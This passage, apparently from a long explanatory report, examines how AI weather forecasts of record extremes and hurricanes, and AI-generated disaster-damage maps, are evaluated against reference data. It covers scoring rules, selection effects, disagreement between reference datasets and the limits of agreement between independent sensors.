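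Most of the temperature scale is irrelevant to someone worried about records, so the threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part above a chosen temperature, such as the old record. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) give an example where the record is 40 °C. The forecast is a bell curve centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so it gives an 84% chance of a record. The temperature then reaches 43 °C.

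The forecast did well on whether the record would fall, with a Brier score of 0.03, but poorly on how hot it would get, because it gave only about a 2% chance of 43 °C or more. The CRPS is 1.45 K, nearly all of it from temperatures above the old record, so the threshold-weighted score is also 1.45 K. If the day had reached only 38 °C, or any other temperature up to 40 °C, the threshold-weighted score would have been 0.60 K, because the forecast put so much probability on breaking the record.

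Now add a more alarming forecast, with the same spread but centred on 43 °C:

| Threshold-weighted CRPS (lower is better) | Outcome 43 °C | Outcome 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast centred on 41 °C | 1.45 K | 0.60 K |
| Forecast centred on 43 °C | 0.23 K | 2.44 K |

Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken favors alarming forecasts, whether or not the alarm was justified. The threshold-weighted score stays proper because the analyst sets the threshold in advance and scores every day, including days when nothing unusual happened.

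### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. All four are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time. In a central part of their analysis, the researchers counted only the days when records were broken. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 range for that place and month in ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model.

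The physics-based model HRES forecast record-breaking weather better than the AI models did. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how far the weather would exceed the old ones. Their errors grew as that margin increased. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

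Errors that grow as record-breaking events become more extreme are weak evidence that AI models cannot go beyond their training data, because even an ideal forecast of the average would show the same pattern. The worry is still reasonable, since an AI model learns from a few decades of past weather, whereas the equations in a physics model do not change when the weather passes a historical record.

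Developers commonly train deterministic AI models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of all the outcomes that could follow. In the example above, that average is 41 °C. Over many such days the forecast is too high as often as it is too low, and its errors average zero. Suppose an analyst keeps only the days that turned out hotter than 40 °C. Those days average 41.3 °C, so the forecast seems 0.3 degrees too low. Days above 42 °C average 42.5 °C, a shortfall of 1.5 degrees, and days above 43 °C average 43.4 °C, a shortfall of 2.4. The shortfall appears because the analyst has discarded cooler outcomes that the average correctly included, and it grows because a higher cut-off discards more of them. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this happens for any ideal forecast of the average, as long as some outcomes could fall on each side of the cut-off.

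Testing forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a bad forecast score better than a good one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that always added 2.5 units to it. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the best forecast and 1.61 for the extremist.

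Zhang has since helped to show how much this matters for real models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three deterministic AI models on records over land in 2022, up to ten days ahead. The results for record heat were:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
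| HRES (physics) | 53% | 35% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27% | 71% | 0.38 |

HRES caught more records partly because it forecast so many, and about two-thirds of its record-heat forecasts were false alarms. It generally came first when scored only on records that occurred. Biegert and colleagues also used a threshold-weighted squared error that covers every day, and HRES came last on it at longer lead times. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss and suits models trained on squared error. Biegert and colleagues then separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, and found that the models differed mainly in calibration. Their forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat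 less.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same statistical method to convert each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that this method fits the conversion to the same data used for scoring, so forecasts made in advance might not achieve the full gain.

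The original finding still matters to anyone who uses a deterministic AI forecast to decide what temperature to prepare for. Such a forecast will usually miss a record temperature, and a hospital more worried about misses than false alarms might sensibly prefer HRES. The broader conclusion that AI cannot forecast unprecedented weather required testing models that give probabilities.

### AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

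Two studies from October 2026 ran that test on weather over land in 2022. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat up to five days ahead. It also included a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, because weather services usually make such corrections before issuing a forecast.

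Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the raw European ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Statistical correction improved the European ensemble's score by 14%. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every run of the raw European ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any run the European ensemble had produced 36 hours and 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, WeatherGen in particular, gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed.

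The AI ensembles' probabilities were also better calibrated. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw European ensemble predicted, and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted. The corrected European ensemble predicted too many records, with only 0.72 occurring for each one predicted. This is partly why it missed as few records as the AI ensembles, and a count of misses alone would not show the excess. Physics models are still needed, because both AI ensembles started their forecasts from ECMWF's analysis of current conditions, which a physics model helps to produce.

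Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles' forecasts of heat, cold and wind two to ten days ahead. At two days, all four beat the European ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS for temperature records, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold, but by ten days the margins had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Wessel and colleagues found a similar decline at shorter lead times for the hottest 1% of temperatures, from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

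The AI ensembles had more trouble with wind. Two days ahead, three of them were 16–19% better than the European ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately lightweight model, was 29% worse. Results also got worse for wind speeds far above the old record. Ten days ahead, for winds that exceeded the record by two standard deviations of the local yearly maximum, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both nearly 5% worse than the European ensemble. WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied more than five times as many such winds as occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen remained better than the European ensemble throughout.

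For heat, the AI lead grew with the margin above the old record, reaching 55–62% two days ahead for temperatures two standard deviations beyond it. Only 28 cases were that extreme, but the European ensemble's probabilities implied about eight times as many, so much of the AI lead came from raising fewer false alarms. Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from occasions when no record fell. So although the result looks like the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, it is weak evidence of how well AI forecasts the worst heatwaves. Avoiding false alarms is useful, since people stop responding to warnings that rarely come true, but it doesn't mean better warning of the heatwaves that do arrive. For cold, WeatherNext 2 also did better when records fell, and its average score on the most extreme ones was about half the European ensemble's (lower is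 better).

### Two versions of the same year

Every score so far compares a forecast with reference data. For global weather, the two common choices are ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts its forecasts. Both combine observations with a physics model, but ERA5 uses an older version of the model and a coarser grid, with cells about 31 kilometres across instead of 9.

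ERA5 and the operational analysis often show different heat records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land in ERA5 for 2022, and 795,818 in the operational analysis. A case is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave produces many. Only 317,268 cases appear in both datasets, which is about half of those in ERA5 and 40% of those in the operational analysis. Some of the mismatched records are on similar days or in neighbouring cells. Others are in mountains and along coasts, where the operational analysis's finer grid captures local differences that ERA5 smooths out. The thresholds for both datasets came from ERA5's history, so a place where the operational analysis is generally warmer than ERA5 will also appear to break more records.

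The choice of reference dataset can reverse a ranking. Both AI ensembles clearly beat the European one on heat records when scored against the operational analysis. Against ERA5, the European ensemble had the better Brier score for records 72 hours ahead, when it is night over most land, and the AI ensembles had the better score at 84 hours, when it is mostly day. The developers had fine-tuned these AI models on the operational analysis, and the models had learned its peculiarities. They gave high probabilities to records that appear only in that analysis, which count as hits against it and false alarms against ERA5. In 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained on ERA5 alone, beat the European ensemble against ERA5 but did worst of all against the operational analysis.

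Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same problem when they returned to deterministic forecasts. They took records that occurred in ERA5 in 2020 and measured the error of each two-day forecast against both references. The forecasts and the events stayed the same:

| Typical error on records | Against ERA5 | Against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
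| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

GraphCast forecasts heat more accurately than HRES when the reference is ERA5, on which GraphCast was trained, but less accurately when the reference is the analysis that HRES starts from. The rankings of Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES reverse in the same way. For wind, HRES is more accurate against both references. The physics model's advantage on record wind is therefore stronger evidence against deterministic AI than its advantage on heat, although it too comes from looking only at records that occurred. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead chose cases in which HRES and an AI model had both forecast a wind record, each AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

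Wessel and colleagues tried to account for the disagreement by treating it as random misclassification. They estimated how often one reference would wrongly label a record if the other were correct, and adjusted the Brier scores accordingly. The AI ensembles then scored better whichever reference was treated as true. The adjustment helps, but it can't correct an error that both references share.

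### A check against weather stations

For a more direct comparison, Wessel and colleagues matched the forecasts to thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations and defined records from each station's own history. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% and WeatherGen by 7%. Three and a half days ahead, the gains were 19% and 16%. Fewer station records also fell outside the range of the AI ensembles (50–52%) than outside that of the European ensemble (62–63%).

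Against thermometer readings, the AI advantage at 72 hours was less than half the 24% and 21% found against the operational analysis. All the ensembles also missed far more of the records. Some loss is likely when a forecast for a grid cell of roughly 25 kilometres is compared with a thermometer at one point, but the size of the drop suggests that agreement with an analysis overstates how well a forecast will do at a particular place.

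The stations are only partly independent of the models. Neither AI model trained on them directly, but ECMWF feeds their readings into both ERA5 and the operational analysis, which the models used for training and to start their forecasts. The forecasts did not use the temperature on the day of a record, so the comparison is still a real test. But a thermometer that always reads too warm could have shifted the analysis, the AI model trained on it and the final check in the same direction. Stations that ECMWF had never used would provide a stronger test. The comparison also excluded stations with less than 20 years of data and some coastal and island sites, so it provides the least evidence about places with short or patchy records.

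### Hurricane forecasts

AI hurricane forecasts can be compared with those of working forecasters. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, in its daily operations. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the average of that model's ensemble with NHC's official forecasts for the same Atlantic storms at the same times. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speeds, in knots.

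| Hours ahead | Track forecasts compared | Track error, NHC | Track error, DeepMind | Intensity error, NHC | Intensity error, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 48 | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 72 | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 96 | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| 120 | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead over NHC on track as slight, but DeepMind's error at 72 hours was 18% smaller. The gap looks smaller when expressed as skill, which is the percentage reduction in error relative to a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion. NHC's skill was 72% and DeepMind's was 77%, a small difference because the baseline's error was so large, at 293.5 nautical miles. The two were nearly level on intensity. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's track error at five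 days was 87 nautical miles against NHC's 112, but NHC had the smaller intensity error at every lead time.

NHC's forecasters could consult the DeepMind model while preparing their own forecasts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate human performance from the AI's. It also omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the model became available too late. Storm names run alphabetically, so those five include Erick, which strengthened much faster than NHC expected before it struck Mexico, and the comparison can't show whether the AI model would have forecast Erick better.

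Forecasts are compared with a "best track", which NHC's analysts reconstruct after each storm. They use judgement to smooth out wobbles too brief for a record with one entry every six hours. Even when forecasters know precisely where a hurricane's eye was, the best track may place it 5 to 10 miles away or more. This discrepancy is trivial compared with the error in a five-day forecast, but it is far larger than the gap of 0.8 nautical miles between DeepMind and NHC at 12 hours.

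Average forecast errors are also subject to a selection effect similar to the one in the dispute over records. NHC scores a forecast only if the best track shows a tropical cyclone both when the forecast was issued and at the time it was for. If a model predicts a strong hurricane for Friday but the storm dissipates on Thursday, that false alarm does not count towards the model's average error.

A single storm can give a misleading impression of a model. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind had the best track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, but that the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) official intensity forecasts beat every model up to four days ahead. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says AI models gave very valuable early guidance for Melissa,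 but warns against judging a new tool by one success or failure.

Preliminary results for 2026 point to a larger AI lead in track forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind's track error was up to 30% lower than NHC's at five days, while its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's. The most accurate intensity forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their biases. These numbers may change because NHC evaluates each season after it ends, using the final best tracks.

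Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. DeepMind had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts shifted back and forth while NHC's moved steadily east. Franklin judged that NHC had settled on the right track sooner. An official deciding whether to evacuate an island may find a steady forecast more useful than a slightly more accurate one that reverses every six hours.

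These hurricane figures score only the average of DeepMind's ensemble, so they don't test its probabilities. NHC shows the uncertainty in its own forecasts with a cone drawn from a set of circles. Each circle is sized to contain two-thirds of NHC's track errors over the previous five years, much as a conformal range takes its width from past errors. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the 2026 circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles.

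### Events too rare to test

The most dangerous events are also the rarest, so they provide the least evidence for testing forecasts. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, ERA5 contained 5,129 cases of record heat over land in 2022, but only 28 exceeded the record by two standard deviations and only four by two and a half. Neighbouring cases often belong to the same heatwave, so there were even fewer separate events. The hurricane comparison has the same weakness, because its 59 five-day forecasts covered only a few storms and many were issued six hours apart.

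Small probabilities are particularly hard to check. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent forecasts without an event would show only that the chance is probably below 0.1%. If a model gives a flood a one-in-a-thousand chance when the true chance is one in five thousand, the error could go unnoticed for years.

Both ensemble studies cover a single year, and neither tested rainfall forecasts. Wessel and colleagues looked only at temperature, which varies smoothly and provides far more usable data than cyclones or downpours. Van Velthoven and colleagues used grid cells of 1.5 degrees, over 150 kilometres from north to south, which smooth out local peaks and gusts. Testing flash flood forecasts requires other evidence, such as reports from the public.

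An AI model trained on the whole world could also have learned from weather similar to a local record, since a temperature never recorded in London may be ordinary in Madrid. Beating the European ensemble on local records therefore doesn't settle whether AI can forecast weather absent from its training data. Wessel and colleagues point to a more direct test, in which researchers remove the extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

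## Comparing AI estimates with independent sensors

After a disaster, satellites, drones and radar often record the same neighbourhood within days of each other, so analysts can compare damage labels from two of them without visiting the site. If the labels for a building differ, at least one is wrong, provided that both describe the building at the same time and use the same definition of damage. If they match, both may be right, or both may have missed the same thing. Such shared errors are likely among sensors that all record roofs from above.

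### Satellite and drone labels for the same buildings

*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compares satellite and drone damage labels for 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian, about nine-tenths of them by Ian. People assigned both sets of labels, but the comparison matters for AI because developers train and test image models on such labels. All 11 datasets the researchers identified take their damage labels from images rather than ground inspection.

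Each pixel covered 2 to 5 centimetres in the drone images and 30 to 64 in the satellite images. Otherwise, the researchers kept the two sets as alike as they could. Both used the same building outlines and the same damage scale (no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed), with a fifth class for outlines that contain no building. The satellite images were taken between five days before the drone flights and two days after, and the researchers left out one area where flooding differed substantially between the images. Eighty-three annotators from two high schools labelled the satellite images, and reviewers corrected the labels. Neither group saw the matching drone images or their labels while working.

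Each building appeared in an average of 2.1 satellite images, so the share of buildings whose satellite and drone labels differed depended on which image the researchers used. When they used the image closest in date to the drone flight, the labels differed for 32% of buildings. The figure was 29% when they chose a matching satellite label wherever one existed, and 36% when they chose a differing one wherever possible.

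The satellite labels usually indicated less damage than the drone images. For buildings with minor damage in the drone images, the satellite label was "no damage" 1.32 times as often as "minor damage". For those with major damage, it was one of the two milder classes 2.38 times as often as "major damage". The two sources showed about the same number of destroyed buildings, which is more reassuring for rescue teams than for people estimating repair costs.

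Even without inspections, these figures set a minimum for the errors. If 32% of buildings have two different labels, and their condition didn't change between the images, at least one label is wrong for each of those buildings. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 32%, so one source must be wrong about at least 16% of buildings. The figures don't set a maximum, because matching labels can both be wrong.

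Although the drone's images are sharper, Manzini and colleagues caution that both labels may be wrong, especially after flooding or storm surge, when much of the damage may not be visible from overhead. They had no ground inspections to check the labels against.

They also compared satellite images with each other. Across 16,261 pairs showing the same building, the labels differed in only 7.4%, so they concluded that inconsistent satellite labelling can't explain the gap with the drones. That is probably right, but the difference between the two comparisons is exaggerated. A review committee looked at all the satellite views of a building together and changed 24% of the labels, which would tend to make them match. Separate teams working on separate images would probably have disagreed more often.

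A model that reproduced the satellite labels perfectly would still disagree with the drone labels on at least 29% of buildings. Manzini and colleagues argue that a ten-point gain in a model's score therefore has questionable value. This goes a little far, since a better model could move closer to both sets of labels. But a higher score against satellite labels alone doesn't show that it has. Manzini and colleagues recommend that models give a calibrated range of labels for each building instead of a single label, and that developers test models on reference data that matches the intended use.

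### Remote inspections after Hurricane Laura

Manzini and colleagues cite Hurricane Laura, which devastated Lake Charles, Louisiana, in August 2020, as an example of the harm bad labels can do. They write that people mislabelled drone images and that repairable houses were demolished as a result. Their source, the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), supports a weaker claim.

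During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) replaced most home visits with remote inspections, which FEMA's *New Process* (2020) described as "comparable to traditional, in-person inspections". According to the National Academies, the agency also used drone images and "windshield assessments", in which inspectors judge a house from a vehicle. Without a close look, inspectors classed too many properties in Lake Charles as substantially damaged, which left repairable houses "slated for demolition". City officials then had local engineers reassess the properties to reverse the windshield assessments. The National Academies do not report any demolitions of repairable houses, or separate the errors made from drone images from those made from a vehicle.

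The evidence is testimony from sessions the National Academies held with 77 people across three states. Thirty of them were in Louisiana, where the sessions took place more than two years after the storm. The National Academies give no count of misclassified houses. Owners could be harmed even without a demolition. Reassessment left damaged homes exposed to later storms for longer, and owners who had to rebuild lost older exemptions and faced elevation requirements more than 50% higher. Local officials told the National Academies that they intended to stop using virtual inspections.

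Remote assessment overstated the damage in Lake Charles. The case involved no AI, but it shows the risk of treating drone labels as the truth. Drones recorded more damage than satellites in the three-hurricane comparison, but they may have overstated it. Sharper images might not have helped much in Lake Charles, because "substantially damaged" is a legal category that depends on what repairs would cost relative to the building's value before the storm, and images don't show repair costs. FEMA warns owners that such a finding can mean elevating, relocating or demolishing the building, although they may appeal, so the decision calls for ground inspection.

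### An AI map of Hurricane Melissa and the analysts' maps

After Hurricane Melissa, an image model gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings across 3,776 square kilometres of Jamaica. UN Global Pulse, the United Nations innovation lab that leads the project, reports "similarity scores" of 0.84 to 0.94 between the model's maps and maps that analysts made by hand. The lab treats anything above 0.8 as good enough for operational use.

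The score of 0.91 is an r², the squared correlation between two sets of numbers, not the share of buildings on which the two maps agreed. UN Global Pulse illustrates it with maps shaded by the density of damage, so the comparison seems to be between areas, not individual buildings. Two maps could mark entirely different houses as damaged and still score close to 1 if they marked similar numbers in each district.

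The score can also be high when the model consistently undercounts damage. Suppose analysts find 10, 20, 40 and 80 damaged buildings in four districts and the model finds 5, 10, 20 and 40. The model has missed half the damage, but r² is exactly 1, because scaling every count by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. UN Global Pulse says a score of 1 means the maps are identical, but that isn't true of a squared correlation.

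If the maps show damaged buildings per square kilometre, some of the similarity may come from where people live. If two maps each flagged a random 30% of buildings in a village of 100, a town of 1,000 and a city of 5,000, both would flag about 30, 300 and 1,500. Their r² would be almost 1, although only about 30% of the buildings flagged on one map would also be flagged on the other. Comparing the share of buildings damaged in each district would remove this effect.

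UN Global Pulse does not report whether the analysts and the model used the same satellite images. If they did, anything not visible in those images is missing from both maps. If the images came from different satellites or dates, a high score is more impressive. Either way, the analysts also worked from imagery, so the score can't measure agreement with conditions on the ground. The analysts' maps came from the European Union's Copernicus emergency service and from UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre. UNOSAT also helped put the system into use and carried out the comparison, so this was not an outside evaluation.

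The relative pattern of damage may be all that matters for deciding which districts need help first, and r² is a reasonable test of that pattern. But the United Nations Development Programme also used the damage maps to work out the volume and location of debris, and estimated more than 4.8 million tonnes across western Jamaica. That total depends on the number of damaged buildings. A map that missed half of them in every district would still rank the districts correctly but, other things equal, would halve the tonnage. Checking the total would require estimates of precision and recall, like those Robinson and colleagues made for their own map of Black River.

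### Radar maps and the Colombian earthquake

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. This makes radar more independent of optical images than a second optical satellite would be. An algorithm can compare the echoes from before and after a disaster and mark where they changed. A collapsed wall can change the echo even when the roof looks intact from above. Rain, moved vehicles or new construction can also change it without any damage.

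Because radar images are usually coarser, many responders expect them to be less accurate. The 2023 earthquakes in Turkey provided an unusually good test, with the largest set of ground observations that the researchers knew of for any disaster. Ainscoe, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites*, scored maps by F1, which combines precision and recall:

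F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The radar maps scored 0.47, while three maps from very sharp optical images scored 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15. One of the optical maps was made by a leading machine-learning method, and the result also held for visual interpretation by people. Within ten days, radar covered the whole affected area, while the sharp optical images covered only 5.4% of it.

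An F1 of 0.47 is still low. If precision and recall were equal, more than half the flags would be false and the map would miss more than half the damaged buildings. Yet the radar maps correlated strongly with the ground observations over areas ranging from neighbourhoods of about one square kilometre to whole provinces. A map can therefore be a good guide to which neighbourhoods suffered most without reliably identifying the damaged buildings, so the high r² for Jamaica is weak evidence of accuracy at any single address.

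After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Colombia in August 2026, the World Food Programme (WFP, 2026) used an AI system to compare images from Sentinel-1, a European radar mission with free data, and combined the results with building footprints. The analysis covered 2.1 million buildings across 150,000 square kilometres, took under five hours and cost less than $20. In the city of Pereira, it classed 8,918 of 81,266 buildings (11%) as damaged.

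WFP's account of the project, updated in October 2026, gives no accuracy figure and mentions no field check. It describes the output as "possible" or "likely" damage and says the analysis helped teams prioritise assessments, which is a sensible use for an untested map. The Pereira figure should not be read as a count of damaged buildings. If the map had a precision and recall of 47%, about 4,200 of its flags would be right, 4,700 would be false, and it would miss another 4,700 damaged buildings. The total would be correct even though most of the flags were wrong. If precision and recall differed, the total would be wrong too.

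Results from the same satellites give reason for caution. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* combined Sentinel-1 radar with optical images at 10 metres per pixel and scored its model from 0 to 1 on how well it distinguished damaged buildings from intact ones in each disaster. The model scored 0.96 for a wildfire in Santa Rosa, California, but 0 for the earthquake in Mexico, where it found none of the scattered damage. When the training data left out the disaster being tested, the model still scored 0.83 for the wildfire but only 0.25 for a tsunami in Indonesia's Sunda Strait. Wildfire damage covers large areas, whereas an earthquake may destroy one building and leave its neighbours intact. The Colombian system may have done better, because the Copernicus study used only the strength of the echoes from the radar data. Ainscoe and colleagues made a different product,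 a damage proxy map, and WFP does not describe its method in enough detail to show which result is the better guide.

WFP could check its system without a field team by running it on two radar images of Pereira taken before the earthquake. Any "earthquake damage" it found would be false, so the result would estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary conditions. This test wouldn't measure how much real damage the system misses. To estimate that, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of buildings, including ones the system hadn't flagged.

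### Estimating errors from three sources

An analyst with only two sources and no inspections can't tell how much of the error comes from each. If a third source is available, the analyst can use triple collocation to estimate the random error in each without knowing the true values. Meteorologists developed the method in the 1990s for ocean winds, which buoys, satellites and weather models all estimate with some error.

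Suppose an AI map, an analyst's map and a radar map each estimate the number of damaged buildings per hectare in many neighbourhoods. Call the estimates x, y and z and the true number T. The method assumes that each estimate follows the truth in a straight line, plus random error:

x = a + bT + error

Here a is a constant offset and b is a multiplier, and both can differ from map to map. If the errors have nothing to do with the truth or with each other, the estimates rise and fall together only because they all follow T. The error in x is then

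error variance of x = var(x) − cov(x, y) × cov(x, z) / cov(y, z)

where "var" is the variance, which measures how widely the estimates spread, and "cov" is the covariance, which measures how far two estimates vary together. The fraction isolates the part of x's variance that comes from the truth. With multipliers b, c and d for the three maps, the covariances are bc × var(T), bd × var(T) and cd × var(T). The fraction therefore reduces to b² × var(T), and whatever variance remains must be error.

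In an invented example, the true numbers have a variance of 8, every multiplier is 1, and the error variances are 2 for the AI map, 3 for the analyst's map and 4 for radar. The three sets of estimates then have variances of 10, 11 and 12, and the covariance between each pair is 8. For the AI map, the formula gives the correct error variance, 10 − 8 × 8 / 8 = 2. It also gives the correct values for the analyst's map and radar.

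Now suppose the AI system and the analyst used the same satellite image, so haze and shadow mislead them in the same places. Their errors have a covariance of 1.5, which raises the covariance between their maps to 9.5. The formula can't tell this shared error from shared truth:

- AI map: 10 − 9.5 × 8 / 8 = 0.5
- Analyst's map: 11 − 9.5 × 8 / 8 = 1.5
- Radar map: 12 − 8 × 8 / 9.5 = 5.3

| Error variance | True value | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the AI and analyst's maps share errors |
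|---|---|---|---|
| AI map | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Analyst's map | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Radar map | 4 | 4 | 5.3 |

The AI map's error variance now looks a quarter of its real size, and the radar map, the only independent source, looks worse than it is. An agency that relied on these figures might drop the radar map, which is its best protection against the mistakes the other two maps share. If the shared covariance had been above 2, the AI map's estimated error variance would have been negative, and that impossible result would have exposed the problem. At 1.5, all three estimates look plausible. An independent fourth source, such as a ground survey, could reveal the dependence, because replacing the analyst's map with it would return the AI map's estimated error variance to 2.

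The hurricane labels show how the same reasoning can fail with real data. If labelling errors are independent, the rate at which two sources disagree is roughly the sum of their error rates. Two satellite labels for the same building disagreed 7.4% of the time, and satellite and drone labels disagreed about 32% of the time. These rates imply errors in about 4% of labels from each satellite source and 28% of drone labels. Manzini and colleagues did not make this calculation, and its results are unreliable because the satellite labels came from similar images and passed through the same review committee, so they could share errors. The same disagreement rates would occur if the drone labels were perfect and the satellite labels were wrong for about 32% of buildings, mostly in the same way.

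Even when the errors are independent, triple collocation detects only random error, so a map that missed five damaged buildings in every hectare, or exactly half the damage everywhere, could appear to have no error. In this form, it also doesn't suit yes-or-no labels for single buildings. A damaged building can only be underrated and an intact one only overrated, so the error depends on the building's true condition. Neighbourhood totals come closer to meeting the method's assumptions, although a neighbourhood with no damage can't be underrated either.

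The method also needs a lot of data. In the invented case with independent errors, the AI map's error variance is 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of that variance from 50 unrelated neighbourhoods would have a standard error of about 0.8. With 500, the standard error would fall to about 0.26. Damage clusters along a storm's path or a fault, so neighbouring areas often provide less information than the same number of unrelated areas.

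### Agreement that proves little

Damage that is invisible from above is the most serious cause of false agreement. Suppose a storm damages 1,000 buildings, and a satellite map and a drone map each show 800 of them with no false positives. If the misses were independent, only about 40 damaged buildings would be missing from both maps. But if 150 of the buildings are damaged only on the inside, both maps miss all 150. If each map also independently misses 50 of the other 850, about 153 damaged buildings are missing from both.

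The overlap between the maps wouldn't reveal the problem. When two searches are independent, an analyst can estimate the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of buildings found in both. Here about 753 buildings appear on both maps, so the estimate is 800 × 800 / 753, or 850. That counts only the buildings with damage visible from above and omits the other 150.

Cloud can also make maps from two optical satellites agree. If software treats hidden buildings as undamaged, both maps will show every building under the cloud as undamaged, even though neither satellite imaged them. The Microsoft lab avoided this in Venezuela by counting cloud-covered buildings separately. Radar works through cloud, and drones can often fly beneath it.

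Estimates from two different sensors can also share mistakes if the models behind them learned from the same labels. The Copernicus study trained its models on radar and optical images from the Sentinel satellites, but all its damage labels came from people who had looked at sharper optical images. A radar model trained this way learns to predict those people's labels, including any that mark an intact house as damaged because water surrounded it. In the system used in Jamaica, analysts can label some buildings to fine-tune the model. If the same analysts also drew the map used for comparison, their habits would affect both the model's estimates and the map. A house missing from shared building outlines also can't appear as damaged on any map that relies on them.

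Two maps can agree by chance. If each flags a random 10% of buildings, they will agree on 82% of all buildings, because both leave 81% unflagged and both flag 1%. Overall agreement, like accuracy, is misleading when damage is rare, so an analyst should check how many of the flagged buildings both maps flagged.

### Disagreement without an error

Two labels for the same building can differ and both be correct if the building changed between them. Hurricane Delta reached Lake Charles only weeks after Laura, and the National Academies describe how it blew the tarps off damaged roofs and let water into the rooms below. A drone image taken before Delta might show a damaged roof where a later inspector would report a ruined interior. Floodwater can rise or drain within hours, so even images from the same day may not be comparable.

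Sources can also disagree because they use different definitions. FEMA counts a home as habitable if it is safe, sanitary and functional, even if it has hurricane damage and repairs are under way, so a map that marks a house as damaged doesn't contradict an inspector who calls it habitable. Scales for ground inspection and for aerial images also use different categories, with no agreed conversion between them, which is partly why Manzini and colleagues did not compare their labels with official assessments.

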